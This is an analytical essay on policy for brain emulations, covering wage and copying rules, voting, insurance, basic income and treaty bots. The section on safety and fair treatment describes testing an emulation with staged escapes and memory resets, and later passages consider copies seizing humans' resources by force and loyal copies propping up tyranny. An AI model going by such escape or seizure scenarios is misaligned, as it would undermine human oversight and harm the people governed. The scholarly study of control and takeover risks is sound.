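Hanson objects on moral grounds to strict limits on copying. He thinks creating lives worth living is good, and raising copies' pay a great deal would prevent most of them from existing. Hughes replied that only existing people have rights. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether living the same life many times is worth more than living it once. If not, a limit on identical lives would lose little of value. But Kent's thought experiment involves isolated emulations with exactly the same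 experiences, whereas copies doing different jobs would soon diverge.

Some of these rules would reward hiding copies much more than others would. The table assumes that a copy costs $20,000 a year to run and that the interest rate is 5%.

| Rule | Saving from hiding one copy |
|---|---|
| Minimum wage of $40,000 a year | $20,000 a year |
| Permits that raise the price of a copy's work to $40,000 | About $20,000 a year |
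| Endowment that covers full-speed running costs forever | $400,000 once |
| Endowment for retirement at a thousandth of normal speed | $400 once |
| Ban on ownership, once pay has fallen to running costs | Almost nothing |

In a passage added to *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson considers a law allowing only robots "born" with enough wealth for a life of leisure. He predicts that it would create a "sprawling, unruly black market" unless enforcement was global and draconian. A rule requiring a $400 retirement fund would be much easier to enforce. A ban on ownership would also be much easier to enforce against people who wanted to make money, but it would do less to deter those who wanted obedient soldiers or enjoyed cruelty.

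### Voting rules

Bostrom and Shulman argue that if anyone could mass-produce minds that reliably supported a cause, a democracy would have to regulate the creation of such minds or give up one person, one vote. If one of a country's 10 million human voters made 30 million copies of herself and every copy could vote, the copies would have 75% of the votes. A law meant to free copies from their makers could therefore give control of the country to whoever made the most copies.

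Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the creator might have to share her vote with her copies. She and all 30 million copies would then have one vote between them. This would remove the incentive to make copies for an election, but some of the copies might live for decades and come to disagree with her. Hanson leans towards treating copies as separate people because he expects them to diverge quickly. Vote sharing would also work badly for preserved people, who are legally dead and have no vote to share. A company that made copies would have no vote to share either.

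Hughes tentatively suggested a parliament with two chambers, one based on personalities and the other on bodies. In the example, the copies would control the chamber based on bodies and have almost no influence in the other. Neither group could pass a law without the other's support, which would protect both from new laws. But if the existing law allowed slavery, the humans could block any attempt to end it.

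Bostrom and Shulman also consider limiting the political power of illegally made copies. This would discourage people from making them, but the copies would lose political rights because of another person's crime.

### The conflict between safety and fair treatment

Bradley and Saad illustrate this conflict with a fictional emulation called Emma, whom a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Engineers repeatedly trick Emma into believing she has escaped, then watch whether she tries to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They also use fear and anxiety to stop her having unwanted thoughts. Later, the company prepares special editions of her for armies and totalitarian regimes.

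Bradley and Saad argue that it would be gravely wrong to treat a human in this way. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds, and that developers should wait until they have resolved the ethical problems. Waiting could also do harm, because cheaper computers would let the eventual first developer run more copies at once.

If the law protected copies from deception and forced changes to their minds, developers would lose some of their best ways of checking that copies were safe. Aspiring dictators would lose them too, because Shulman's method of building a loyal force depends on similar tests and resets. The law might also rule out Bostrom and Shulman's inspector, which has to forget every search. The inspector could consent to this, but its consent would mean little if engineers had altered its mind until it agreed.

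Bostrom and Shulman propose keeping the saved states of early AI systems so that people can compensate the systems when strict safety measures are no longer needed. This partial remedy could be extended to emulations at little cost, but they would have to rely on a later government to provide the compensation.

### Insurance, shared ownership and basic income

Hanson has suggested that workers could insure themselves against a collapse in wages. In one version, an investor splits a share in an index fund into two assets. The first becomes the whole share if, before a set date, the proportion of people in the labour force falls from over 35% to under 10% within ten years. Otherwise, the second does. The investor takes no risk by splitting the share, because the two assets together are always worth one share. If the first asset cost 10% of the share price, a worker could buy $400,000 of cover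 for $40,000. If that asset paid out and the fund had kept its value, the $400,000 would provide $20,000 a year at 5% interest.

This insurance would spread the gains from copying without anyone having to inspect computers. The contract would need to count only biological humans, since free copies might otherwise count as part of the labour force. But many people could not afford the cover, and its price would rise as the event grew more likely.

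Governments could instead give everyone shares. Hughes asked whether Hanson had in mind distributing mutual fund shares to people in both rich and poor countries, and said he would welcome this. Income from the shares could replace some of the wages people lost. This would work less well if most profits went to a leading private project in which the funds owned no shares, or to a state that kept the technology for itself.

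A basic income would reach people who had never bought insurance or shares, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that copies could quickly exhaust it. A country that paid 50 million people $20,000 a year would spend $1 trillion. If copies also qualified and cost $2,000 a year to run, making more of them would be profitable until the payment fell to $2,000. The same budget would then be split among 500 million recipients, 450 million of them copies, and humans could not live on their share. To keep the payment high enough for humans, the country would have to limit copying or pay copies less.

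As a compromise, Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds that benefit from them very efficiently, and 0.01% to humans. Humans would still be rich if the economy became large enough. For 0.01% of output to equal today's total, output would have to grow 10,000-fold. This would take about 200 years if output doubled every 15 years, or about 13 months if it doubled every month. Bostrom and Shulman's later paper suggests a larger share for existing humanity, such as 10% of resources and wealth, distributed broadly.

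Copies might eventually vote to take the humans' share or seize it by force. Among other measures, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement. That would give enormous influence to the people who designed those minds or chose whom to copy.

### Rules for states and lead projects

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson suggests trying to reduce inequality from emulations through the same factors that determined who gained from computers, such as standards, marketing and regulation. He expects regulatory approval for emulated workers to take months or years. Regulators could use that time to require that emulations run on several companies' hardware, so that no single supplier controlled the market. Such a rule would do little to limit a government that ran its own copies without selling any.

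Bostrom and Shulman would allow autonomous military and security forces only if several groups in society supervised them jointly. For example, parliament and the courts might both have to approve new copies of emulated soldiers. This would make it harder for a single leader to turn wealth or technical skill into military power. The supervisors would also need a way to stop the soldiers directly, because a leader who already commanded a loyal force could ignore a court order.

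They suggest that countries use "treaty bots", digital minds built to enforce agreements. The idea resembles Shulman's earlier proposal for joint inspection teams of copies. Each country would need to be sure that the other had not hidden a flaw in the bot. The less technically advanced country could design the bot and the more advanced country could inspect it, but this works only if the less advanced country can build a good enough bot. Like Shulman's loyal copies, such minds could also keep a tyranny in power.

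A treaty could answer Hanson's objection only if it closed every free wage zone, which might eventually require giving inspectors access to almost every computer in the world. Hughes discusses Nick Bostrom's proposal for a singleton that would restrain harmful competition, and accepts that most people would not want to live under a despot or a superintelligent AI. A democratic world government might be more acceptable, but anyone who took control of its inspectors could shut down their rivals' copies and keep running their own.
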